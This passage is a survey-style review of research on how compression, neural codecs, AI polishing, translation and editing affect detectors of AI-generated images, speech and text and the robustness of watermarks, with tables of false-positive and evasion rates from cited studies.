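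Hill then applied harsher ordinary edits to 25 images: stronger compression, halving the size and restoring it, and cropping to the central 80%. The AUC fell to 0.75, and the measure flagged every cropped image as an AI re-render. Cropped photographs scored 0.86 on average, higher than the median of 0.80 for pictures that OpenAI's gpt-image-1 had redrawn. Cropping shifts everything in the frame, so the measure compared each patch with a different part of the original scene and was detecting moved content.

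Replacing the patch scores with a single description of the whole picture fixed most of this. Cropping changed the description by 0.042 on average, while gpt-image-1 changed it by 0.135, and the AUC for separating the AI outputs from all five ordinary edits was 0.989. Hill adds that none of the 125 edited copies scored above the lowest AI output, which contradicts an AUC below 1 on the same images. The fix was also tested on only 25 photographs and one generator, and Hill acknowledges that an AI copy faithful enough to match the original would pass as unprocessed.

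These results depend on having the original. When Hill tried to identify which of the six systems had produced a picture, comparing it with the original gave the right answer 51% of the time. Two methods that used only the output were right 37% and 22% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A newsroom with a picture from an unknown account usually has only the output.

### Real photographs with synthetic traces

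Conventional compression mostly makes AI images look real to detectors, but compression by neural networks can make real images look synthetic. JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025, uses one neural network to turn a picture into a compact set of numbers and another to rebuild it. Rebuilding involves upsampling, as image generation does. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, found that the rebuilt photographs have frequency peaks like those of synthetic images, though less pronounced.

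They compressed real and AI-made pictures with the standard's reference software at several file sizes and ran nine detectors with fixed thresholds. Averaging their results over the nine gives these rates:

| Format | Real images reported as AI-made | AI images reported as real |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11% | 28% |
| JPEG AI, 1.0 bit per pixel | 28% | 30% |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 bits per pixel | 39% | 27% |
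| JPEG AI, 0.25 bits per pixel | 56% | 20% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | 72% | 14% |

As files got smaller, the detectors scored both real and AI images closer to "AI". They missed fewer AI images, but this was not an improvement, because they were reacting to the codec. The averages also hide large differences between detectors. At 0.5 bits per pixel, where the pictures still look almost identical to the originals, one detector's false positive rate was 2% and another's was 98%. The second detector still flagged 97% of real images at the highest quality in the table. Cannas and colleagues report that adding JPEG AI pictures to the training data may reduce the problem, but describe that result as preliminary. The number of real photographs affected would depend on how widely cameras, phones and websites adopt the format, which no compression test can measure.

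The autoencoder of an image generator works in much the same way as JPEG AI. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, works on a compressed version of a picture, which one network produces and another turns back into pixels. The synthetic traces that Mandelli and colleagues found in their laundered photographs came from these two networks alone, with no text prompt and no new content. This kind of laundering is less unusual than the word suggests, because JPEG AI also compresses a photograph with a neural network and rebuilds it, and people may soon do that every day to make files smaller.

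### Speech on calls and in apps

Audio researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. A perfect detector scores 0% and random guessing scores 50%. Because the threshold is set anew for each test, the equal error rate, like AUC, doesn't show which kind of error a fixed threshold would produce.

Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran seven detectors on real and fake speech after conventional compression with MP3, AAC or Opus, a format common in internet calls. They also ran them on speech processed by seven neural codecs, which compress speech with trained networks. One large detector, XLS-R-2B, had an equal error rate of 1.0% on a collection called FoR. After conventional compression, the rate was 1.1% at 96 kilobits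 per second, 9.8% at 24 and 35.7% at 12, the setting closest to a poor call. After the neural codecs, the rate averaged 51.2%.

Those low-bitrate results only approximate telephone speech, because Abdullah and colleagues picked one of the three conventional formats at random for each recording and did not model a phone network's dropouts or background noise. Compression sometimes helped detection. AASIST, an older detector, had an error rate of 44% on uncompressed FoR recordings, which is close to guessing, but about 16% after conventional compression at 24 kilobits per second or more.

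Neural codecs are a problem for detectors because many recent speech generators also use them, predicting a string of codec tokens that the codec's decoder turns into sound. Developers often cannot get enough output from proprietary generators, so they pass real speech through a codec and train detectors to label the result fake. These detectors did worst in the tests. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned to treat codec traces as evidence of forgery, so they would label a real voice message sent through a neural codec as fake.

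An equal error rate alone does not show whether a detector is mistaking real speech for fake or fake speech for real. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) separated these errors by testing compressed real speech with untouched fakes, then untouched real speech with compressed fakes. With the codecs DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates, the errors came mostly from real speech being scored closer to fake. X-Codec, which also encodes the meaning of speech, instead mainly weakened the evidence in fakes. The same detector could therefore make opposite errors on calls from apps that use different codecs.

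When both real and fake speech were compressed with DAC at 0.5 kilobits per second, AASIST's equal error rate was 63%. This is worse than guessing, and it means the detector tended to rate real speech as more likely to be fake than the fake speech. The bitrate is far below the lowest that Abdullah and colleagues used for conventional formats, so this is an extreme case rather than a typical call.

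There is less evidence on noise suppression. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) reports that applying a commercial speech enhancer to damaged recordings before detection made detectors considerably more robust to noise and MP3 compression. EnCodec still caused a substantial drop in performance, even though the speech sounded good. Because the researchers had damaged the recordings before enhancing them, the result does not show how often enhancement makes a clean recording of a real person look synthetic.

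Kim and colleagues tried to repair the codec by adding small trainable parts to DAC and using the AASIST detector to guide their training. The error rate fell from 63% to 14%, and two detectors not used in the training also performed better. This only helps if the companies that run calling apps adopt such a codec.

Abdullah and colleagues trained a detector to give a recording and its compressed copy nearly the same internal description. Its average error rate on audio compressed with neural codecs was 12.8%, against 28.7% for existing detectors. But codec traces are sometimes real evidence that speech was generated. On CodecFake+, a collection of speech from codec-based generators, the version trained with all seven codecs had an error rate of 31%, against 4% for XLS-R-2B, which had done no better than chance on compressed speech.

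## Experiments on polished, translated and paraphrased text

Ordinary processing of text is mostly rewriting, and LLMs now often do it. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi et al., 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of the messages about writing asked the model to edit, critique or translate the user's own text. Text edited or translated this way resembles a photograph saved with JPEG AI, in that a person made the original and a neural network produced the version that reaches the detector.

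### What text detectors measure

Likelihood-based detectors use a language model to score how predictable a text is. The model reads from left to right and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Pangram, a company that sells a detector, gives the example of a sentence about taking a dog for a walk, where "walk" is a likely next word and "harbinger" an unlikely one. The usual summary of these probabilities is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words that appear. LLMs tend to choose probable words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI-generated text.

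Suppose the model gives the four words of a phrase the probabilities 0.2, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.05. The perplexity is about 13.5. An LLM then polishes the phrase by replacing the rare second word with one that has a probability of 0.4. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity falls to about 5.4, even though a person wrote the other three words.

Newer detectors include Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the words in a text with alternatives that a model might have generated, and Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two models. All of these detectors can mistake predictable human prose for AI text.

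Pangram trained its detector on human texts paired with closely matching AI texts, which pushes the network to learn differences in wording rather than topic. A detector trained only on fully human and fully AI-written examples has to classify a polished text as one or the other.

Polishing does not always raise a text's detection score. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts an experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After the essays were revised with AI assistance, the rate fell to 11.6%, probably because the originals' plain wording was predictable and the AI made it more varied. Professional human editing can also move scores in either direction, according to *Style as a Confound* (2026).

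Researchers disagree about whether polished text is a weaker form of AI text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) looks for a direction in a language model's representation of text that separates machine writing from human writing. The more heavily an AI had edited a human text, the further the text moved towards the machine side. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 stylistic features in about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text, with words spread more evenly. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than its human source, with words spread less evenly. The main effect of editing was a lower share of content words, which is a weak sign of whether an AI generated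 a text.

Both results can be true, because a network's internal representation captures much more than 14 counts. One detector may therefore classify polished text as partly generated while another classifies it as human-written.

### Polished abstracts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 published English abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 date from 2013 to 2015, before LLMs were in general use, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: one from the abstract alone, one from the abstract and the article, and one written from scratch using the article. Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, scored every version, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a flag.

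| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64% | 80% | 38% | 49% |
| Rewritten with the article at hand | 80% | 82% | 45% | 51% |
| Written afresh from the article | 97% | 97% | 84% | 85% |

The results for the older abstracts are easier to interpret because those abstracts were written without LLMs. Flags on the recent originals may be errors or may reflect real AI use, in unknown proportions. The flag rates varied a lot by field. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry originals from 2023 to 2025 and 27% of the theology originals.

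Pangram was very good at detecting that a model had been used on a text, with an AUC of 0.98 for telling the 2013–15 originals from their abstract-only rewrites. But it usually gave the same label to author-written abstracts that Gemini had reworded as to abstracts that Gemini had written from scratch. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 barely helped, reducing the share of flagged rewrites among the recent abstracts from 85% to 80%.

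These rates do not apply to someone who only corrects grammar, because the prompt told Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. Karr and colleagues describe the outcome as closer to light generative rewriting than to grammar correction. They also use it as a stand-in for AI help that complies with guidelines, but whether it complies depends on the institution.

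They then ran every version through Undetectable AI, a commercial humaniser. Afterwards, the two detectors flagged between 1.5% and 4% of the versions Gemini had rewritten or written. For the 2023–25 abstracts, Pangram flagged 3.3% of the humanised originals and 3.4% of the humanised Gemini versions, so a flag at that threshold was practically useless for identifying which abstracts Gemini had worked on. The study did not check whether the humaniser preserved the scientific meaning.

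Karr and colleagues conclude that honest AI editing carries a higher risk of sanction than using a humaniser to evade detection. Their comparison counts a rewritten abstract as human when calculating the rate of unfair flags, and as AI when calculating the rate of evasion. They warn in the appendix against treating the two rates as parts of a single error table. Still, an author who openly polishes text with AI is much more likely to be flagged than one who hides the use of AI. The study measured flags rather than sanctions, and it used published abstracts rather than student essays.

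### Polished peer reviews

Some scientific conferences let reviewers use an LLM to polish a review but not to write it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors could enforce such a rule. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had LLMs produce versions with different amounts of human input. For the polished versions, they gave the LLM only the human review and told it to improve grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the content. They discarded any polished version more than 25% longer than the original.

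Pangram and GPTZero label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The table gives the share of texts that each labelled "AI" in the harder part of the collection, which uses newer models and more varied prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| An LLM expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
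| An LLM wrote it from the paper and detailed reviewing advice | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the conference guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The two detectors differed widely in how often they labelled polished reviews "Mixed", which seems the right label for them. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human" and about 22% "Mixed", while GPTZero labelled 10.5% "Human" and about 86% "Mixed". A conference that permits polishing could penalise only "AI" verdicts, but would wrongly accuse about three in every hundred reviewers who polished. A conference that bans LLMs could penalise "Mixed" as well, but Pangram would still miss three quarters of the polished reviews. Reviews that an LLM had expanded from a person's key points arguably deserve the "Mixed" label most, but Pangram gave it to only 5.8% of them.

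Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% false positive rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference with over 75,000 reviews. This assumes that every reviewer uses AI to polish their reviews. If a third did, there would be about 750. The rate also depended on the polishing model. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3.

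Reviewers can also break the rule without meaning to. When Saha and colleagues relaxed their instructions, LLMs added new technical points to reviews they were only supposed to polish. This happened more when the prompt included the paper under review, did not explicitly say to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft, which the models treated as a target. Pangram labelled about 20% of such reviews "AI", and it did so more often for prompts that more often led to added content. In these cases the label may be correct in that a model supplied some of the substance, even though the reviewer intended only polishing.

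Lighter tools led to fewer "AI" labels. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that Grammarly, a writing assistant, made on 100 human reviews. Pangram labelled 89 of the edited reviews "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". Asking an LLM for a personal style, such as British spelling and short sentences, gave an "AI" rate of 2.4%.

Undetectable AI evaded detection much less often on peer reviews than on the abstracts. Pangram labelled 44.6% of the humanised, fully AI-written reviews "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed", and GPTZero labelled 86.7% "AI". This may be because the reviews are about twice as long, which gives a detector more evidence, or because the versions or settings of the tools differed. Neither study separates these explanations. An evasion rate measured on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

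The humaniser also made reviews that followed the rules more likely to be flagged. GPTZero labelled 3% of the polished human reviews "AI" before humanising and 65.6% afterwards. A reviewer who had only polished her own work, then humanised it for fear of being flagged, would have been trying to hide the polishing, but the detector could have wrongly labelled her review "AI".

### The amount of polishing

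Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the abstracts that Gemini reworded, but labelled only about 3% of the polished reviews "AI", or about 25% if "Mixed" counts too. The studies used different models, kinds of text and ways of turning Pangram's output into a verdict, but the instructions given to the models probably explain much of the gap, since relaxing them raised the rate within the peer-review study. "Polished by AI" can mean anything from moving a comma to writing a new text on the same subject, so a single false positive rate for it means little.

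In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) varied the amount of polishing. They had five LLMs polish 300 human texts to 11 requested degrees, expressed either in words, from "extremely minor" to "major", or as a percentage of the words, from 1% to 75%. After removing versions whose meaning had drifted too far, they ran 12 detectors on 14,713 texts. Most detectors had false positive rates between 1% and 8% on the untouched originals, but they flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts after the lightest polishing by GPT-4o, depending on the detector.

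More polishing often made little difference to how often detectors flagged a text. A trained detector called RoBERTa-large flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the request was to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it was to change 75%. The requested amount is only a rough guide to the actual one, so Shan and colleagues, who gave similar instructions, measured the changes afterwards.

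The choice of LLM also mattered. When the polishing was extremely minor, detectors flagged 45% of the texts polished by Llama 2, an older model, and 25% to 32% of those polished by newer models. Saha and Feizi point out that two students could ask for the same help and only one be accused.

The largest drop in detection accuracy in these studies was on Arabic text. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, had ten LLMs polish 400 articles published in 2020 or earlier. Originality.AI, the best commercial detector in their test, correctly recognised 92% of the untouched articles as human, but only 12% after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them when asked to change 10%. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose LLM, to label articles "AI" or "Human". Its accuracy fell from 84% on the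 untouched articles to 58% on those that Llama 3 had slightly polished.

Some of these articles may have changed more than "slightly" suggests. Almohaimeed and colleagues set their similarity cut-off at 5%, whereas Saha and Feizi discarded any polished text less than 85% similar to its original. But similarity was high for nine of the ten polishing models, so loose filtering is unlikely to explain a fall from 92% to 12%.

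### Translation and back-translation

Translation replaces every word of a text, but the evidence on whether this triggers detectors is mixed and has changed with the tools. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) found that detectors correctly classified 96% of human-written documents but did worse on human-written documents that had been machine-translated. It concluded that translation leaves traces of AI even when the original is entirely human-written.

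More recent tests suggest that AI translation rarely leads Pangram, at least, to classify text as AI-generated. Translate a Book's *Translating with AI Does Not Trigger AI Detectors* reports that Pangram scored 495 of 500 samples from 100 translated books as human-written. The company sells AI book translation, so it has an interest in this result. It acknowledges that it tested only a few translation models and, apart from one manual check with GPTZero, only one detector.

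Saha and colleagues found somewhat higher rates on peer reviews. They knew of no public collection of reviews in other languages, so they translated human English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and then back into English. They used Google Translate in one direction and DeepL in the other, because a single translator might restore its own earlier phrasing. The share that Pangram labelled fully "AI" was about 1% at its lowest and reached 4.5% for one combination. These reviews began in English and may have kept some English phrasing, so reviews originally drafted in Japanese could give different results.

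Detectors may flag translated text less often than rewritten text because a translator has to follow the source sentence by sentence, which leaves less room for a model's usual style. None of these experiments tests that explanation. They also provide little evidence about general LLMs asked to translate and polish a text in one step.

Translation can also hide AI-written text. *ESPERANTO* (2024) found that back-translation greatly reduced the share of LLM-written texts that nine detectors caught, while a detector built to resist it lost only 1.85%. Paraphrasing had a similar effect in the 2023 test, where the tools' accuracy fell from 74% on unmodified AI text to 42% after a person had edited it and 26% after machine paraphrasing.

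Back-translation can be used to detect machine-translated text. *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* (2019) translated sentences into French and back several times. In its example, the wording changed a lot in the first round, slightly in the second and not at all in the third. A sentence that a machine has already translated therefore tends to change less than one that a person wrote. The method can show that a sentence has probably been machine-translated, but a multilingual author's translated manuscript and an LLM essay disguised by translation would both change little.

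### What counts as AI-generated text

The 2019 method treated translated text as machine text, while a translation company treats it as the human author's work. The choice of definition affects error rates, because flagging a human article that an LLM translated is a correct detection under the first and a false positive under the second.

The argument for the broad definition, which Geng and Poibeau found in most papers, is that a machine chose the words and any translation errors are the machine's. The argument against it is that the claims, the evidence and the order of the argument are the author's, and many rules about AI writing are meant to protect those. Conferences have taken no explicit position on translated reviews. Saha and colleagues think a rule that permits polishing should also permit translation, as long as the tool leaves the technical content largely unchanged.

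Test data labelled as human-written may not be. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), which tests detectors on Kazakh, takes its human examples from public text from before 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. This cutoff rules out ChatGPT but not machine translation, which is much older, and the paper acknowledges that some passages read like machine translation and may not be human-written.

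Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, separate the facts about how a text was produced from the rule for labelling it. The facts, which they call the text's "genesis", are whether each word or word fragment came from a person, an AI or a mixture, and which prompt produced it. A labelling rule then divides the text into spans and labels each one. The rule for a whole document labels it "AI" if the share of AI words reaches a threshold τ.

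Suppose a student's essay has 20 sentences of equal length and an LLM wrote six of them. Four are transitions between paragraphs, which the teacher allows, and two contain new arguments, which the teacher forbids.

| Labelling rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Whole document, τ = 25% | AI |
| Whole document, τ = 50% | Human |
| Sentence by sentence | 6 sentences AI, 14 human |
| Sentence by sentence, counting only forbidden prompts | 2 sentences AI, 18 human |

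Each of the four labels is correct under its own rule. The last is closest to what the teacher cares about, but it requires the prompts, which the finished essay does not contain. Dycke and colleagues also describe a rule that compares a text with a body of human writing and accepts any span that matches, whoever wrote it.

Translation is also a problem for this scheme, because the choice of how to count translated words determines the label before any detector runs. If every translated word counts as AI, the AI share is 100% and the document is labelled "AI" at any threshold. If every word counts as a mixture, the share is 0%, because the formula counts only words of purely AI origin.

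Dycke and colleagues tested detectors under different rules on AI use. They had 99 people write more than 350 texts in an editor that logged every edit and prompt. Participants could ask an LLM to continue their text or revise part of it. Existing detectors often did well under some rules but not others. High accuracy under the definition used in a test may therefore not carry over to a university's own rules.

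Some developers have added classes to their detectors. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that its two-way detectors could not separate polished human text from generated text, so it trained one to distinguish human-written, AI-polished and AI-generated text. Its polished examples all came from one prompt asking for better fluency and clarity, which may not represent other kinds of polishing. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *Beyond the Final Actor*, use four classes to distinguish who created a text from who edited it. Human text polished by an LLM therefore gets a different label from LLM text that someone humanised, since the two often have different consequences under the rules. The detector still has to infer the order of events from the final wording.

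### Estimating the extent of AI editing

A detector can also estimate how much an AI changed a text. EditLens, built by Thai and colleagues, does this with a score between 0 and 1. To create training examples, they had three LLMs edit human texts using 303 prompts, which ranged from small corrections to complete rewrites. They then measured how far each edited version was from its original. One measure compares numerical representations of the two texts, and another is based on how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original. To check these measures, they asked three people which of two edited versions contained more AI editing, and the measures agreed with them moderately well.

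In use, the detector has only the edited text. The best prediction it can make is

f(y) = E[Δ(X, y) | Y = y],

which is the average amount of editing over all the originals that could have led to that text. The score reflects what usually happened in the training examples, so two authors who end up with the same paragraph get the same score, even if one wrote it unaided and the other had an LLM rewrite a rough draft.

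EditLens correctly classified 90.2% of a test set of human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for an earlier version of Pangram. Three of the four researchers behind EditLens list Pangram as an affiliation, and EditLens had an advantage because it was trained on examples made in the same way as the test set. The F1-score of EditLens, averaged over the three classes, fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on emails, a kind of text not included in its training, and to 0.850 on text from an LLM not used in its training.

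The scores mostly rise with the amount of editing. When AI edited the same human text five times in succession, the average score rose with each edit. Among texts edited with Grammarly's default prompts, those edited with "Fix any mistakes" scored lowest, and those edited with requests to summarise or add detail scored highest. A university could set its threshold to allow proofreading and still flag heavy rewriting. But the training data already reflects part of that judgement, because Thai and colleagues decided by inspection which changes were too small to count as AI editing.

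A score in the middle of the scale does not show whether an AI edited a human text or a human edited an AI text, which matters for detecting laundering. One AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 on average. When human experts edited AI-written text, the score fell by 0.33 on average, and it fell in 89% of the documents. An author who had an LLM rework her draft and a student who reworked an LLM's draft can therefore both get middle scores.

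Shan and colleagues tested two smaller versions of EditLens on their own collection. The better one separated human from AI-edited text with an AUC of 0.97, and edited from generated text with an AUC of 0.85. Their simple classifier, which uses the 14 style features, scored 0.80 on the first task and 0.98 on the second. Averaging the scores of the two gave 0.94 and 0.99, which suggests that much of the difference between editing and generation is detectable when the editing is a single pass over a human text. They used only three openly available LLMs as editors and took their editing prompts from Thai and colleagues, so the test was not completely independent.

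The approach is already in commercial use. Pangram 3.0, which builds on EditLens, sorts text into four categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated with two grades of AI assistance between them, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. Saha and colleagues ran this version on peer reviews, and it labelled more than 90% of those that an LLM had expanded from human notes as simply "AI".

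*MixDetect* (2026) breaks the score down further by estimating AI editing word by word. Its overall score is the share of the text that the AI edited multiplied by how heavily it edited that share. An essay scores 0.08 if an AI edited 10% of it at an intensity of 0.8, or 80% of it at an intensity of 0.1. The first might be an inserted argument and the second a grammar check, and a single overall score doesn't distinguish them. The score stayed almost the same when one person edited another person's text, which is reassuring for authors who use a human copy-editor. The overall scores rank texts much as EditLens does, with a correlation above 0.9, but two detectors can agree and still make the same mistakes.

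## Experiments on watermarks after ordinary editing

An AI company chooses its own watermark signal, so it can calculate how often that signal would appear by chance. Editing can still weaken the signal until a detector cannot distinguish it from chance.

### How an image decoder reaches a decision

Most image watermarks carry a message with a fixed number of bits. The decoder returns a message for every image, including images that never had a mark, so the decision depends on how many of the returned bits agree with the message that the company embeds. In an unmarked photograph each bit should agree about half the time, like a coin toss. The chance that an unmarked image agrees in at least m of k places is then

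(1/2ᵏ) · Σ C(k, i), summed from i = m to k.

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) sets its detection thresholds according to the accepted false positive rate. At one false positive in 10,000 unmarked images, a 100-bit message needs 69 matching bits, so the decoder still reports the mark after an edit has flipped 31 of them. A 30-bit message needs 26, so five flipped bits are enough to lose the mark. Adding bits does not help indefinitely, because each bit gets a smaller share of the invisible change to the picture. In the paper's tests, a 1,024-bit mark was no more robust than 256-bit marks.

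They also checked the coin-toss assumption on 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits did not behave exactly like fair coin tosses, but the predicted and measured detection rates differed only slightly at false positive rates of 1% and below.

A watermark based on brightness makes it easy to see how edits flip bits. *Luminark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a picture into patches and secretly assigns each one a brightness threshold and a rule, "above" or "below". During generation, the system nudges each patch towards the assigned side of its threshold. The detector then counts the patches that match their rules. About half match in an unmarked image, so requiring at least 63 matches out of 100 patches keeps the false positive rate under 1%.

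Mild compression and noise barely change the average brightness of a patch, so few patches cross their thresholds. Strong brightening pushes most patches above their thresholds. Patches with the rule "above" then match, those with the rule "below" fail, and the number of matches falls back towards half the patches. Cropping shifts the grid, so the detector compares each patch with the wrong threshold unless it searches for the original alignment. Watermarks in fine detail are instead most vulnerable to JPEG compression.

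### The text test and dilution by rewriting

Text watermarks use the same kind of count. In a widely used design, each time the model chooses a word, a secret key and the preceding word split the vocabulary into a "green" part and the rest. The model favours green words. If the green part makes up a share γ of the vocabulary, a person who knows nothing about the key will use about γT green words in a text of T words. For a text with G green words, the test statistic is

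z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the green count lies above the count expected by chance. Real systems count word fragments, but whole words are easier to follow.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and a marked model writes 200 words, half of them green. Chance would give 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. The text has 100, so z is about 8.2. Suppose also that the test reports a watermark when z reaches 4, which unmarked text does roughly once in 30,000 cases. Anyone who rewrites part of the text without the key will hit green words only a quarter of the time. These are the expected results:

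| What happens to the 200 marked words | Words tested | Green words | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 | 8.2 |
| Someone rewrites half of them | 200 | 75 | 4.1 |
| Someone rewrites three quarters of them | 200 | 62.5 | 2.0 |
| Someone translates the text | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| An author places them among 600 words of her own | 800 | 250 | 4.1 |

The z-score falls in proportion to the share of the text that somebody rewrites. Longer texts can withstand more rewriting because z grows with the square root of the length T. An 800-word marked text starts at 16.3 and still scores 4.1 after somebody rewrites three quarters of it.

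Scattered edits weaken the watermark more than the same number of edits to adjacent words, because the green list for each word depends on the word before it. Changing one word resets two checks, its own and the next word's. A copy-editor who changes every fourth word therefore resets about half of the checks, which lowers the score as much as rewriting a continuous half of the text. Translation removes this kind of watermark because it replaces every word.

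The arithmetic fits the steep fall in detection that Sadasivan and colleagues produced by repeated paraphrasing. Google's SynthID also has a text version, which favours words by a different rule. In its developer documentation, Google describes this mark as robust to cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but warns that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. These descriptions do not include error rates, so they do not show how much rewriting it takes to remove the mark.

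### Which image marks survive which changes

Abud and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of image watermarks so far. They tested 32 methods, of which 26 add a mark to a finished image and six build it into the generation process. They applied 34 kinds of processing to 1,000 photographs and 1,000 AI-generated images, then measured how often the decoder still found the mark at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

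| Change | What happened to the marks |
|---|---|
| Moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes, small crops | Many modern marks survived, while the oldest ones failed beyond mild JPEG |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | Most failed, apart from a few with a way to recover the alignment |
| Heavier crops | Among the most damaging of the conventional changes |
| Regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the picture | Most marks added afterwards failed, and some built-in marks survived |
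| A second mark from the same method | The original usually disappeared, unless the method uses keys and the keys differed |

The edits that damage watermarks most differ from those that most degrade image quality. A rotated photograph looks as good as before, but its watermark no longer lines up with what the decoder expects. People usually rotate photographs by only a few degrees, to straighten a horizon, and the 30-degree test does not show how much such a small rotation damages the watermark.

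Image size also affects the results. JPEG compression at quality 50 flipped an average of 20% of the watermark bits in images of 299 × 299 pixels, but 7% in images of about 2040 × 1300. Decoders shrink large images to a fixed size before reading the watermark, which averages away small errors. A 100-bit watermark with 20% of its bits flipped can still be detected at a 0.01% false positive rate, but a 30-bit one usually cannot. A small copy on a web page may therefore fail a check that the full-size file passes after the same compression.

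The case in the last row of the table could easily happen by accident. Two companies might license the same watermarking method, and a user might make a picture with one company's generator and touch it up with the other's editor. If the method has no keys, the second mark overwrites the first. Marks from different methods interfered with each other much less, and built-in marks were almost unaffected.

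Attacks designed to remove watermarks succeed against most of those compared, consistent with the proof that no watermark can resist every attack.

SynthID was not among the 32 methods. Google's own paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), reports testing a version called SynthID-O against colour changes, noise, overlays, loss of quality and combinations of these. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder found the mark in more than 99% of images overall, even in the worst-case setting, and found it in more than 98% after combinations of changes, the hardest category. It beat the next best method by 16 percentage points in the worst case and 9 points under random changes.

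At these rates, compression or a colour filter would rarely explain a missing SynthID mark. However, the mark's developer reported them, and at a false positive rate ten times the one Abud and colleagues used, so we cannot place SynthID in their ranking. In both comparisons, StegaStamp, an older mark, was very robust because it changes the picture visibly.

### Edits by an AI editor

Watermark developers have long tested their marks against compression, cropping and noise. Many people now edit pictures by typing an instruction such as "make it brighter" into an AI tool, which may redraw the whole picture. *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues) and *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (Gu, Tang and colleagues), both from March 2026, examine how this affects watermarks. Both papers state that the numbers in their tables are hypothetical, so they contribute an argument, and the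 measurements have to come from other work.

A diffusion editor mixes the picture, or a compressed version of it, with random noise, then removes the noise step by step while following the instruction. If ᾱ is the share of the signal's original power that remains after mixing, the watermark's power relative to the noise is proportional to ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ). A light edit might keep ᾱ at 0.9, which gives a factor of 9. A heavier edit might lower ᾱ to 0.2, which gives a factor of 0.25, so the watermark would be 36 times weaker relative to the noise than in the light edit.

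Removing the noise doesn't restore the watermark. The network has learned to turn noisy pictures into natural-looking ones, so it removes a faint, invisible pattern as if it were noise. Large features, such as a dog or a sofa, survive because they dominate the picture. Gu and colleagues use the data processing inequality to prove that if I bits of information about a B-bit message remain after the noise is added, the chance of reading the whole message correctly is at most (I + 1)/B, even after denoising.

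That bound applies to recovering the full message, but a decoder can often detect a mark without recovering its message. If an edit flips each bit of the 100-bit mark with a probability of 31%, about 11 bits of information remain, so the chance of recovering the full message is at most 12%. Yet on average 69 bits still match, which is just enough to report the mark. The decoder could therefore still recognise the company's mark after an edit that makes it impossible to tell which user's account produced the picture.

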